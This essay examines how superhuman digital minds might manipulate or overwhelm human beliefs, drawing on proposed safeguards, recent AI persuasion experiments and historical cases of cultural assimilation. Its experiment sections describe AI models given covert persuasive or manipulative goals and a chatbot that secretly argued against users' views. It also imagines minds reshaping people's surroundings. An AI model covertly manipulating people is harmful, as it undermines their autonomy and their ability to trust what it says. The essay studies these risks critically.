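# Protecting Humans from Manipulation and Interference by Superhuman Minds

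## What would the protections be, and what would they protect against?

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers, whether engineers built it as an AI or copied it from a human brain. A superhuman mind is a digital mind far more capable than any human at reasoning, prediction and communication. Even if such minds lived peacefully beside biological humans and were broadly willing to obey rules, people could still lose control of their beliefs and values, because advice, argument and example can change a person as thoroughly as force can. Philosophers and AI researchers have begun to outline rules to prevent this, but most of their proposals are short and untested.

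The worry rests on the expectation that digital minds could multiply quickly and think much faster than people. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that software can be copied exactly and quickly, so a population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as the human population does over centuries. Computer chips also run at clock speeds millions of times higher than the firing rates of neurons. From this they infer that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. At a thousand times human speed, a ten-second pause in a conversation gives the digital mind nearly three hours to plan its next sentence. They also think it plausible that digital minds will cost less to keep alive than humans do, though a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum found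 little argument for this in the paper. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, adds that digital minds could transfer skills to one another, so all the copies could soon have whatever skill at persuading people one of them had learned.

The problem remains even if an AI means well. Human societies let people argue with one another almost without limit. This works partly because speakers and listeners have roughly equal abilities, so a listener can take time to think about an argument, ask a friend, or find the flaw in it. These defenses are weaker against a speaker who has foreseen them all. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, therefore hold that freedom of speech needs adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities, much as campaign finance laws may restrict the speech of billionaires. Existing systems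 already show a hint of this gap in ability. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that in the experiments of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people gave more of a cash bonus to charity after talking with an AI than after talking with recruited canvassers.

### Five words for influence

Persuasion is any communication meant to change what someone believes, wants or does. Rational persuasion uses honest reasons and evidence that the hearer can examine. Deception is deliberately causing someone to believe something false. Manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. Coercion narrows a person's choices through force, threats or penalties.

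*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, similarly treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion and deception as one kind of manipulation, following the earlier *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). Other authors use "persuasion" only for the rational kind. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which concerns AI agents influencing one another, separates deception from persuasion because deception takes different skills, such as spotting what the target cannot check. Manipulation is the hardest of the five to define, and philosophers still have no agreed theory of it. Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025) describes it by its relation to rational persuasion, deception and coercion.

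*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion and deception, concedes that there may be no bright line between rational and manipulative persuasion, for instance when a speaker selects facts to support a case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a surgeon who knows that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate. Both figures are true, and the surgeon has to mention one of them first. Such cases are borderline among humans, but they might make up most of what a superhuman mind says if it could predict which true fact would sway each listener.

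### Four dangers

Deliberate manipulation is the most familiar danger, and Akbulut and colleagues tested a mild version of it. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India, they gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health. In one condition they told the model to use specific manipulative techniques, and in another they gave it only the covert goal and told it not to deceive. A control group read information cards slanted towards the same goal. The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much people changed, so a regulator who counted those techniques in a transcript could misjudge the harm. Law-abiding superhuman minds would presumably not manipulate people if a rule forbade it, but the humans who direct them might look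 for ways around the rule.

Honest persuasion could also become irresistible. Imagine a woman who asks a superhuman mind whether her religion is true. It believes the answer is no and says so. It makes only accurate statements, cites its evidence, and chooses from thousands of sound considerations the six that will persuade her most. By evening she has left her church. This is not deception, and arguably not manipulation either. Yet if an equally able mind with the opposite opinion could have strengthened her faith just as honestly, her new conviction depends on which mind she happened to ask.

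*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, published in *Philosophy & Technology*, develops a version of this worry for AI that is highly persuasive but not reliably truthful. It argues that once arguments from such AI are common, people lose their warrant for beliefs they formed through argument. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat, in which a discovery removes the support for a belief without showing the belief to be false, as when someone learns that the thermometer they relied on was broken. The paper's case is weaker against minds that are truthful, but people would still need a way to know this. *A Mechanism-Based Approach* also notes that rational persuasion can still lead to harm when people lack access to all the important information.

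A third danger is that AIs could change people's views and values without intending to. A child who spends most of the day with a digital tutor meant only to teach algebra may pick up its sense of humour and its idea of fair play. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an online essay, suggests that friends and partners probably shape people's views far more than existing persuasion campaigns do, because campaigns get little personal time with their targets. AI companions, tutors and therapists would have plenty of that time, and could have large effects without superhuman skill. A forum discussion, *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?*, contains the claim that human values will inevitably change in a society that humans share with AIs, and that it will become increasingly hard for AIs to work out what humans would have valued without them.

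The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the inevitability of some influence does not justify "nudges", subtle and non-coercive influences on people's choices. Passengers in a crowded subway car cannot avoid bumping into each other, but that does not entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. By the same reasoning, a superhuman mind is not entitled to steer people just because it cannot help affecting them. This argument does not settle the tutor's case, where the influence really is accidental.

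The fourth danger is cultural domination, in which a stronger society displaces a weaker one's language, beliefs or institutions, with or without force. Suppose digital minds working in a world language offer the fifty thousand speakers of a small language better songs, better schooling and quicker settlement of disputes. Each family accepts for good reasons of its own, and two generations later the old language survives only in archives, though nobody in any of these conversations was to blame. Bostrom and Shulman raise a similar concern when they warn that important values and norms may be fragile in the face of AI-shaped culture and propaganda. They suggest that societies may have to take deliberate steps to preserve the conditions for stability, reflection and purposeful improvement.

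### Bostrom and Shulman's safeguards

The *Propositions* includes a set of safeguards in its part on "mental malleability, persuasion, and lock-in," though Bostrom and Shulman put the whole document forward "very tentatively." Besides persuasion by powerful AIs, or by people using them, they foresee neurological technology that directly adjusts human motives and electronic interventions that reprogram digital minds. Exact copies of a digital mind also share its weaknesses, so an attacker could experiment on one copy until an attack worked and then use it on the rest.

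Stronger standards of informed consent address mistakes people make about themselves. Someone who agrees to a change of motives may fail to foresee its drawbacks, and the new motives will then make them reluctant to reverse it. A man who has asked for total devotion to a cause, for example, will not want to give it up afterwards. Better information beforehand would prevent some of these mistakes, but it would do less against a persuader who can produce the consent itself, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent. Bostrom and Shulman see the same weakness in the consent of AIs, because a designer could engineer it.

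Restrictions on certain kinds of mental modification would go further, presumably binding even people who are willing to be modified. They would protect people from pressure by employers, religious authorities, political movements, friends and family. Bostrom and Shulman worry especially about pressure to adopt extreme loyalty to a faction, which could lead rival groups to demand ever more commitment. They also mention governments that instil loyalty by coercion and criminals who exploit their victims. If the law bans installing unconditional loyalty in anyone, an employer cannot make it a condition of the job.

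Bostrom and Shulman propose limits on exposure to persuasion itself. People would deal with extremely persuasive systems only through special interfaces or with the help of guardian AIs, which act for a human and screen, explain or block what other AIs say. The same requirement would cover environments that such systems have significantly modified. This is a sensible extension, because a superhuman mind could influence people by redesigning their town or news feed, without communicating with them directly. Bostrom and Shulman would also restrict the deployment of extreme persuasion abilities until finer-grained defences are ready. Because these limits depend on how powerful the persuasion is and not on whether it is honest, they are the most likely of the proposed protections to stop an honest argument that nobody can resist, but also the most likely to keep good arguments from people who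 would have benefited from hearing them.

Norms, laws and technical standards for dealings between AIs and humans would discourage exploitative, manipulative or polarising patterns. In a separate section on epistemology, Bostrom and Shulman add the idea of prohibiting AI deceit in various domains. A ban on deceit is fairly definite, but the broader proposal for norms, laws and standards is the vaguest on the list. It also has to provide much of the protection against unintended influence and cultural domination, where no single act breaks a rule.

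Two remaining safeguards fit digital minds best. One is cybersecurity that improves as break-ins become more harmful. The other would let an earlier saved state of a digital mind observe the effects of a later modification and then approve or veto it. Biological humans have no saved states, which is a serious disadvantage because no other measure on the list would let a person's earlier self judge the change. Humans can still go slowly, and Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many specific permanent choices early, especially those that might accidentally destroy the will to reverse them.

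### What isolation would cost

Keeping superhuman minds away from humans altogether would be simpler than any of these protections, but it would give up most of what Bostrom and Shulman hope for from advanced AI. They describe it as a possible "epistemic prosthesis" that would help people discern more truths and make better estimates. They think people would need this help most for predicting the consequences of their actions while AI is rapidly changing the world. If citizens could easily assess complicated issues, politicians would have a stronger reason to solve problems instead of managing appearances. Military rivals might avoid some wars if they overestimated their own strength less, and neutral judgements of fact could make treaties possible that now fail because there is no clear standard for what counts as a breach.

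In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Shulman used the COVID-19 pandemic, whose damage he put at more than $10 trillion, to illustrate how trusted AI advisers could help. He argued that they could have told local officials in Wuhan what served the country's larger aims and helped them justify passing on bad news. In the United States, he said, they could have pressed leaders to overrule the public health agency that held up other laboratories' tests while its own test was failing. He thought they could also have shown governments that spending far more on faster vaccines would pay for itself. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, questioned this because people often distrust sources with good records and politics is about power as well as understanding. Shulman granted that someone who asks ChatGPT how to regulate its maker, OpenAI, has reason to distrust the answer. The benefit therefore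 depends on people being able to verify an adviser's honesty, which Bostrom and Shulman expect to be difficult even when the adviser is honest.

Contact with superhuman minds could also help people keep their own commitments. The techniques that might rewrite someone's motives could instead protect that person's higher ideals from momentary temptation, for example by breaking an unwanted addiction or making it easier to keep a promise or stick to a long-term savings plan. A blanket ban on mental modification would rule out these uses too. Even without a ban, people could lose much of the value of contact. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that people faced with AI that can argue for arbitrary views will become stubborn and sceptical towards arguments in general, and so lose AI's help in finding out what is true.

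### Human rights for minds that are not human

Davis (2022), in *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, objects that the list is too conservative and too anthropomorphic, because Bostrom and Shulman try to adapt the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to minds that its concepts never suited. Davis imagines a political campaign that trains propaganda AIs to argue with voters, and the AIs keep arguing after the candidate loses. Davis argues that asking whether they have a right to free speech misses what is odd about them, because training might have made posting matter to them the way breathing matters to a human. In Davis's view, the real mistake was giving them a purpose that people did not want carried out.

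Bostrom replied in the comments that readers were looking at "the wreckage of an abandoned book project", whose working outline he and Shulman had decided to publish as it stood. In partial defense of the approach, he guessed that reasoning by analogy probably works poorly in this area, but that deduction from first principles might go wrong at least as often. He hoped that using both would give a better chance of avoiding a fatal error.

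The objection is strongest against the proposals about what humans owe to AIs. It applies less to the safeguards against persuasion, because these protect humans, and ideas such as consent and undue pressure developed around human psychology. Davis's second point is harder to dismiss. Human habits of fairness may have evolved among creatures of roughly equal power, and humans have seldom extended them to other animals when they wanted something the animals had. Humans would be in the animals' position relative to superhuman minds. Rules modelled on those between citizens would then hold only as long as the stronger party wanted to keep them or someone could force it to.

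## How strongly can AI already change what people believe?

In text conversations lasting about 15 minutes, the best AI systems now shift people's political opinions more than champion debaters do. The effects look much smaller outside such experiments. How worrying this is for a future with far stronger minds depends on why the results differ and on what gives AI its advantage.

### Champions and canvassers

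The charity experiment mentioned earlier was the last of four in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Between October 2025 and May 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the researchers subtracted that group's change in agreement from the results.

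The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best in every group except the random laypeople could win up to £1,000.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues; typically about 10,000 past conversations | 6.9 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Best tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
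| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | Chose the issues; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI systems | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 to 14 |

No individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the human's group.

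The coaching tool let debaters question the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more facts but gained only one point, which could easily have been chance.

Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages worked better. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the average number of such claims statistically accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness.

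The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation, though. The paper's figures imply that the coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation, yet they matched an AI that made 12. The researchers also restricted speed and length together, so it's unclear which restriction mattered more.

In the fourth experiment, eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years competed with an AI to persuade people to donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

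Most of these effects wore off. When researchers followed up with participants five to ten months after the opinion experiments, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also gone after about four and a half months.

### Where the advantage comes from

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) examined what makes some AIs more persuasive than others. They had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

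Making models larger increased their persuasiveness less than many people had feared. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o were 3.5 points apart, though they apparently differed only in post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves. To train for persuasion directly, the researchers built a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would change a person's mind most, and the chatbot sent that one. This raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial one. Post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%.

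The instructions given to the model also affected how persuasive it was. Of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values, the most effective was to offer plenty of facts and evidence. This was 27% more persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. The researchers attribute much of the pattern to information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion.

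The more persuasive settings also produced more errors. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of claims inaccurate. The errors probably didn't cause the persuasion, because telling one model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. A superhuman mind that never said anything false might therefore be almost as persuasive as one that did, since it could presumably find as many true claims as it wanted.

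People are poor at noticing when a persuader makes false claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, cast some doubt on the role of information. In two experiments with 19,145 Americans, they tested seven models on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. On tuition, conversations with AI raised support by 20 percentage points, and a campaign advertisement raised it by 13.5. These figures count people who crossed into support, so they are not comparable with shifts on a 100-point scale. The gap was wider on the minimum wage (13.6 points against about 6), but a technical fault had blanked out the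 advertisement, so the researchers estimated its effect from an earlier study. The advertisements lasted a minute at most, so part of the AI's lead may reflect more time with the audience.

Instructions to use information made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat more persuasive but cut the persuasive effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20 percentage points to 11. Chen and colleagues analysed 4,790 conversations and found that changes of opinion were strongly linked to urging people to act, but not clearly linked to citing sources and numbers. The calls to action may not have caused these changes, since a model may make them mostly to people who are already changing their minds. The findings still suggest that AI can persuade in more than one way, and that the best method varies from model to model.

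Changing what people do may also need different methods from changing what they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AIs ask British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, talking to an AI raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. The models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures, and giving people information about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised with the cause.

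### Labels and covert arguments

A rule requiring AI to identify itself may do little to protect people from persuasion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested such labels on over 1,500 Americans. The messages moved their views by almost 10 percentage points whether the label named an AI or a human expert, and most participants believed the label (Hedrih, 2026, *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*).

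In conversation, labelling an AI might even make it more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a human. Those who believed their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people saw an AI's position as fixed in advance, so they had little reason to try to change it. Disclosure is still useful for other reasons, but it looks like a weak defence against persuasion.

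All these experiments presented a persuasive message to people who had agreed to take part. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came closer to everyday use. The researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. Some received one that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others received an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had a single openly persuasive conversation afterwards. The covert chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point over the eight weeks, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

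The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for political campaigns run with current chatbots, but it is less clear that slow influence is weak in general. The covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, and it argued about a single policy. The open conversation also came at the end, and much of its effect might have faded within months, as happened in the British experiments.

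### Is there a ceiling?

People who expect a limit on persuasion usually point first to the difficulty of getting people's attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have volunteered to read long messages. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections tried AI in text messages to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them. Tadepalli notes that in one campaign only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to the chatbot, and at most a fifth of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is at most about three in every thousand voters targeted.

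Tadepalli also points out that Republicans did about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weaker evidence, because many things affect an election and these advertisements don't converse with voters.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly argues that being persuasive is easier than holding people's attention or permanently changing their views. Lower costs could partly offset these difficulties. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods, a saving that would be useful to a campaign but not transformative.

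Human psychology may also limit how persuasive AI can become. McKenna's draft paper *Sophistry on Steroids?* argues that people have evolved to notice signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or does not have their interests at heart, so persuasion may be too difficult for any future technology to do much better than humans. But the paper relies on studies in which AI only roughly matched human persuaders, and the experiments with debaters have since superseded them. This vigilance would also give the least protection against a speaker who really was trustworthy, as a law-abiding superhuman mind might be.

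People also differ, so an argument that persuades one person may not persuade another. Even the AI that beat the debaters won over no more than half of those who began opposed. The slow gains from larger models also suggest that persuasion has limits. If each tenfold increase in computing power kept adding 1.6 points, a model with a million times as much would gain less than ten points. But a trend extrapolated that far is weak evidence, especially since post-training has already produced larger gains than model size has.

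The case against a ceiling is that superhuman minds would have advantages that the experiments left out. For example, their speed would give them more time to plan. Today's models beat the debaters while replying almost instantly. Current models gain little from trying to tailor arguments to individuals, but with more planning a superhuman mind might work out which argument suits which person.

The argument that people pay little attention to persuasion would be weaker if they had long relationships with an AI. Voters ignore campaign texts because they didn't ask for them, but people would go to a superhuman tutor, doctor or companion because they wanted its help. It would also matter less that persuasive effects fade if people talked to the AI every day. The researchers who ran the experiments with debaters leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect. They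 also warn that the AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. An AI could become one of those trusted persuaders, and any such limit would then protect people less.

Bostrom and Shulman's proposed limits would also cover control of people's surroundings, which is even further from anything these experiments tested. Tadepalli explicitly excludes cases like an AI manipulating a platform's recommendations.

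There is therefore fairly good evidence of a ceiling on how much unsolicited political messages from the AIs of 2026 can change people's beliefs. But there is almost no evidence on whether a ceiling would hold for a superhuman mind that people consult every day for years, so it would be rash to design protections on the assumption that human stubbornness will be enough.

### Capping speed and length

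The tie between the coached debaters and the slowed-down AI suggests a simple rule that AIs write no faster and no longer than people do. This cap would have two advantages. Inspectors could check it by counting words and seconds, without deciding what counts as manipulation, and it would limit honest persuasion as well as dishonest. Software outside the AI would probably have to enforce the cap, because the models in the experiment followed length instructions only loosely, and the researchers had to adjust the target every day to get the right average.

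Even if the cap worked perfectly, it would only bring AI's persuasiveness down to that of a coached champion debater, who still moves opinions by almost ten points. Few people today regularly talk with a champion debater, but under the cap everyone could talk with several. A limit on each AI would also do little if ten AIs could take turns with the same person, so the rule would have to count everything that person received from all of them.

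A cap on typing speed would not limit thinking speed, so a superhuman mind could still choose its few words with great care. How much this matters depends on why making many claims persuades people, which the researchers could not determine. If each claim adds a little, or if people take a long list as a sign of a strong case, a cap on length should keep working against stronger minds. But a long list may also help because it is more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener finds convincing. A mind that could identify that argument in advance would need only a sentence, so the cap would offer little protection.

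There is also less reason to expect a cap to prevent AIs from getting people to act. The researchers tested it only on opinions, and in the petition experiments the volume of information did not drive signing. A cap would not affect an AI that influenced people through their surroundings. It might also make AIs harder to recognise, since participants rated the slowed-down AI as more human.

The cap's main drawback is that people would learn less. Under the cap, people's ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Someone who wants a contract explained before signing it tomorrow needs a long answer quickly. A law could exempt information that people ask for, but much of AI's current persuasive power seems to come from giving information, so the exemption would also allow a good deal of the persuasion that the cap would otherwise prevent.

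A rule requiring accuracy would have fewer drawbacks than a cap on length. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. Several leading models could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, but instructions to give only accurate information made them far worse at raising it. Such a rule protects people best when what they already believe is true. It would not help the woman whose superhuman adviser talked her out of her religion with six accurate reasons, and a cap on length would probably have allowed all six.

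## What happened when stronger societies set out to convert weaker ones?

The persuasion experiments followed people for months at most, so they cannot show what happens to a culture over generations. The closest evidence comes from Christian missions and colonial assimilation, in which societies with more wealth, weapons and technical knowledge tried to change the beliefs and customs of others.

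Governments of stronger societies used force when they banned ceremonies and jailed spiritual leaders, and dependence when they made income or schooling conditional on compliance. They also sent children to schools that raised them in the stronger society's ways. Prestige led people to change without being ordered to, since people tend to imitate those who seem powerful. Many people also took up a new religion or tool because they wanted it. Peaceful superhuman minds would presumably not use force, so it matters how much of the change happened without it.

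### Force and dependence

Canada coerced Indigenous peoples and made them dependent on the government. According to the summary of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada's 2015 report, the government outlawed Indigenous spiritual practices and confiscated sacred objects. It replaced Indigenous governments with band councils whose decisions it could override. In the 1880s it introduced a pass system, without legal authority, to confine people to their reserves. It also moved some reserves from good farmland to remote, poor land.

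The Commission calls this cultural genocide and finds that Canada had a material motive for it. If Canada had absorbed every Indigenous person, it would have had no reserves to maintain or treaties to honour.

The policy did great damage but failed in its aim, because Indigenous peoples refused to give up their identity. This is some evidence that cultures are hard to destroy. But the people under attack could see what the government was doing. In 1957 the principal of a Saskatchewan school said it could never have a student council, because "in so far as the Indian understands the department's policy, he is against it." A gentler policy might have met less resistance.

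### Taking the children

Canada's first prime minister, John A. Macdonald, told parliament in 1883 that a child who went to school on a reserve would learn to read and write but would keep his parents' habits and way of thinking. Macdonald wanted to remove children from their parents' influence as far as possible. At least 150,000 First Nations, Métis and Inuit children attended the residential schools, which churches ran with government money. A later legal settlement covered 139 of the schools, and the last federally supported ones stayed open until the late 1990s.

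*The Long Term Effects of Forcible Assimilation Policy* (Feir, 2013) explains how the government filled the schools. From 1920 the law required Indigenous children aged seven to fifteen to attend whatever kind of school an official designated. Truancy officers could take children from their homes, and courts could fine or imprison the parents. After 1945, families who refused could also lose a substantial monthly allowance.

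For many years pupils spent half the day on lessons and religion and the other half learning trades, which in practice often meant manual labour. Staff kept brothers and sisters apart and punished children for speaking their own languages, sometimes with beatings that left permanent scars. Many children did not see their families for years. A senior Catholic official, Andre Renaud, wrote in 1958 that a residential school could "surround its pupils almost twenty-four hours a day with non-Indian Canadian culture", whereas day pupils went home to their own culture.

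The Commission found records of 3,201 deaths between 1867 and 2000, according to the University of Alberta's summary of the findings. From 1941 to 1945, the death rate was 4.9 times that of children at other schools. The true total is probably higher. Anglican Journal's *New details about missing children in TRC final report* says the Commission's chair, Murray Sinclair, thought it might reach 6,000 because the government stopped recording deaths around 1920. Former students also made 37,951 claims for injuries from physical and sexual abuse, according to the Commission's final report, cited in Mas's *By the numbers*.

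Canada had modelled its system on that of the United States. *Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative Investigative Report* (Newland, 2024) lists 417 American federal boarding schools in 37 states or territories and confirms that at least 973 children died. They died between 1819 and 1969, and the government acknowledges that the actual number is greater (Anchorage Daily News, *At least 31 Alaska Native children died in federal boarding schools*, 2024). The investigators also identified 18,624 children by name (Equal Justice Initiative, *Federal Investigation Finds At Least 973 Children Died*).

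Feir tried to measure how the Canadian schools affected survivors' later lives. After correcting for the way officials chose children, Feir estimated that the schools weakened students' ties to their culture and improved their economic outcomes. A simple comparison between former students and other Indigenous people suggests instead that the schools mostly made people poorer and did little to their culture. That comparison is misleading because the children officials sent away tended to have stronger cultural ties and poorer economic prospects to begin with.

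The correction relies on regional differences. When the government began closing the schools after 1945, the Catholic Church resisted more strongly where it had few other institutions. Children of the same age in different communities therefore had different chances of attending a residential school, for reasons that had little to do with their families.

| Outcome in adulthood | Estimated effect of attending (percentage points) |
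|---|---|
| Finished high school, among those who reached it | +17 |
| Had a job | +15 |
| Received government transfers | −16 |
| Lived outside Indigenous communities | +16 |
| Took part in traditional activities | −10 |
| Spoke an Indigenous language at home | −8 |

The schools had a large effect on language, given how few former students would have spoken an Indigenous language at home anyway. About 20% spoke one at home, and Feir estimates that at least 27.6% would have if they had not gone to these schools.

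The economic gains are a weak defence of the schools. The estimates come from adults surveyed in 1991, so they leave out everyone who died as a child. They also compare the schools with poor alternatives, since the day schools were underfunded too and a residential school was often the only way to reach high school. The educational gains also didn't last into the next generation. *The Intergenerational Effect of Forcible Assimilation Policy on Education* (Feir, 2015) found that children whose mothers had attended were healthier than they would otherwise have been but did worse in education.

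Feir concludes that removal from family and community caused most of the cultural loss. Former residential students were more likely as adults to speak an Indigenous language and to live on a reserve than Indigenous people who had also left home for school but lived elsewhere, mostly in non-Indigenous foster or boarding homes. Feir also concludes that the company of other Indigenous children may have preserved some of their culture, even in schools that punished them for speaking their languages. The comparison between these groups covers only people under 49 who had studied away from home, so it is less secure than the main results.

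If Feir is right, a rule against suppressing human languages or customs would miss much of the danger. An AI tutor could praise a child's language and still weaken it by taking up hours the child would have spent with grandparents and friends. A limit on the time children may spend with superhuman minds would address this more directly, though parents who valued the tutoring would resent it.

### Missions that people sought out

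Christianity spread through much of Africa with less direct compulsion. The Christian share of sub-Saharan Africa's population rose from about 5% in 1900 to 57% today. *The Economics of Missionary Expansion* (Jedwab, Meier zu Selhausen and Moradi, 2021) traced how this began in Ghana by mapping every mission there from 1751 to 1932. The number of missions grew from one to 1,832 over that period.

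Missions spread into an area after a railway reached it, not before, and they grew more where people earned money from crops such as cocoa. In their summary for the African Economic History Network, Jedwab and colleagues take this as a sign that richer and better-connected Africans wanted missions more, and note that Africans paid for the missions' services. Ghana never had as many as 70 European missionaries at one time, too few to preach to the hundreds of thousands who converted. African converts did most of the preaching, although Europeans kept the senior posts.

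This is closer to free adoption than anything in the Canadian schools, but colonial power was still in the background. The colonial government paid the churches annual grants and built the railways for military as well as commercial reasons. Missions also provided most of the formal schooling and health care in colonial Africa, so a family that wanted either might have had nowhere else to go.

Even where people chose freely, their choice depended on who reached them. In 1847 the Presbyterians and Methodists divided southern Ghana between them, and more than 170 years later the boundary is still visible in where their members live. Differences in temperament are unlikely to explain this. Like the woman whose faith depended on which superhuman mind she asked, these people might have ended up with different beliefs if someone else had reached them first.

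Chance could also give a religion prestige. During a famine in 1932, rain fell while Catholics in the northern town of Jirapa were celebrating Mass. People took this as a sign of divine power, and many converted. The area is still much more Catholic than places farther away, though its people are just as poor. A superhuman mind that could forecast rain reliably would not need luck to gain prestige, and people might then trust it on questions unrelated to the weather.

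### Two explanations of conversion

In *African Conversion* (1971), the anthropologist Robin Horton argued that missions mostly sped up a change that was already under way. He started from the idea that traditional African religions typically had two levels. Lesser spirits looked after a particular community, and a more distant supreme being was responsible for the whole world. People in an isolated village paid more attention to the spirits, because most of what they needed to explain, predict and control was local. As trade and travel drew them into a wider world, the supreme being became more important to them. Christianity and Islam offered a developed account of such a being.

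Horton drew on John Peel's research into the Aladura churches of the Yoruba of what is now Nigeria. Some Yoruba Christians broke with the missions and followed African leaders but kept orthodox doctrine. Others founded the Aladura churches, which also had African leaders but taught unorthodox doctrines. These breaks suggest that converts had religious needs that the missions did not meet, and that they felt free to change what they had been taught.

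The spread of missions along Ghana's railways also fits Horton's theory, since the railways connected people to a wider world. But the theory explains at most why people turned towards one universal god, not why some became Methodists and others Presbyterians. In 1973 the historian Humphrey Fisher published a reply that concentrated on conversion to Islam. Horton had based his argument chiefly on Christianity, as Fisher later recalled in *The Juggernaut's apologia*. Horton answered in a tone that Fisher found "rather acid".

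Even if Horton was right, the stronger societies could still have had a lot of influence, because their railways, markets and armies did much to widen people's horizons. If superhuman minds changed human life as much, they could shift people's beliefs a long way without trying to convert anyone.

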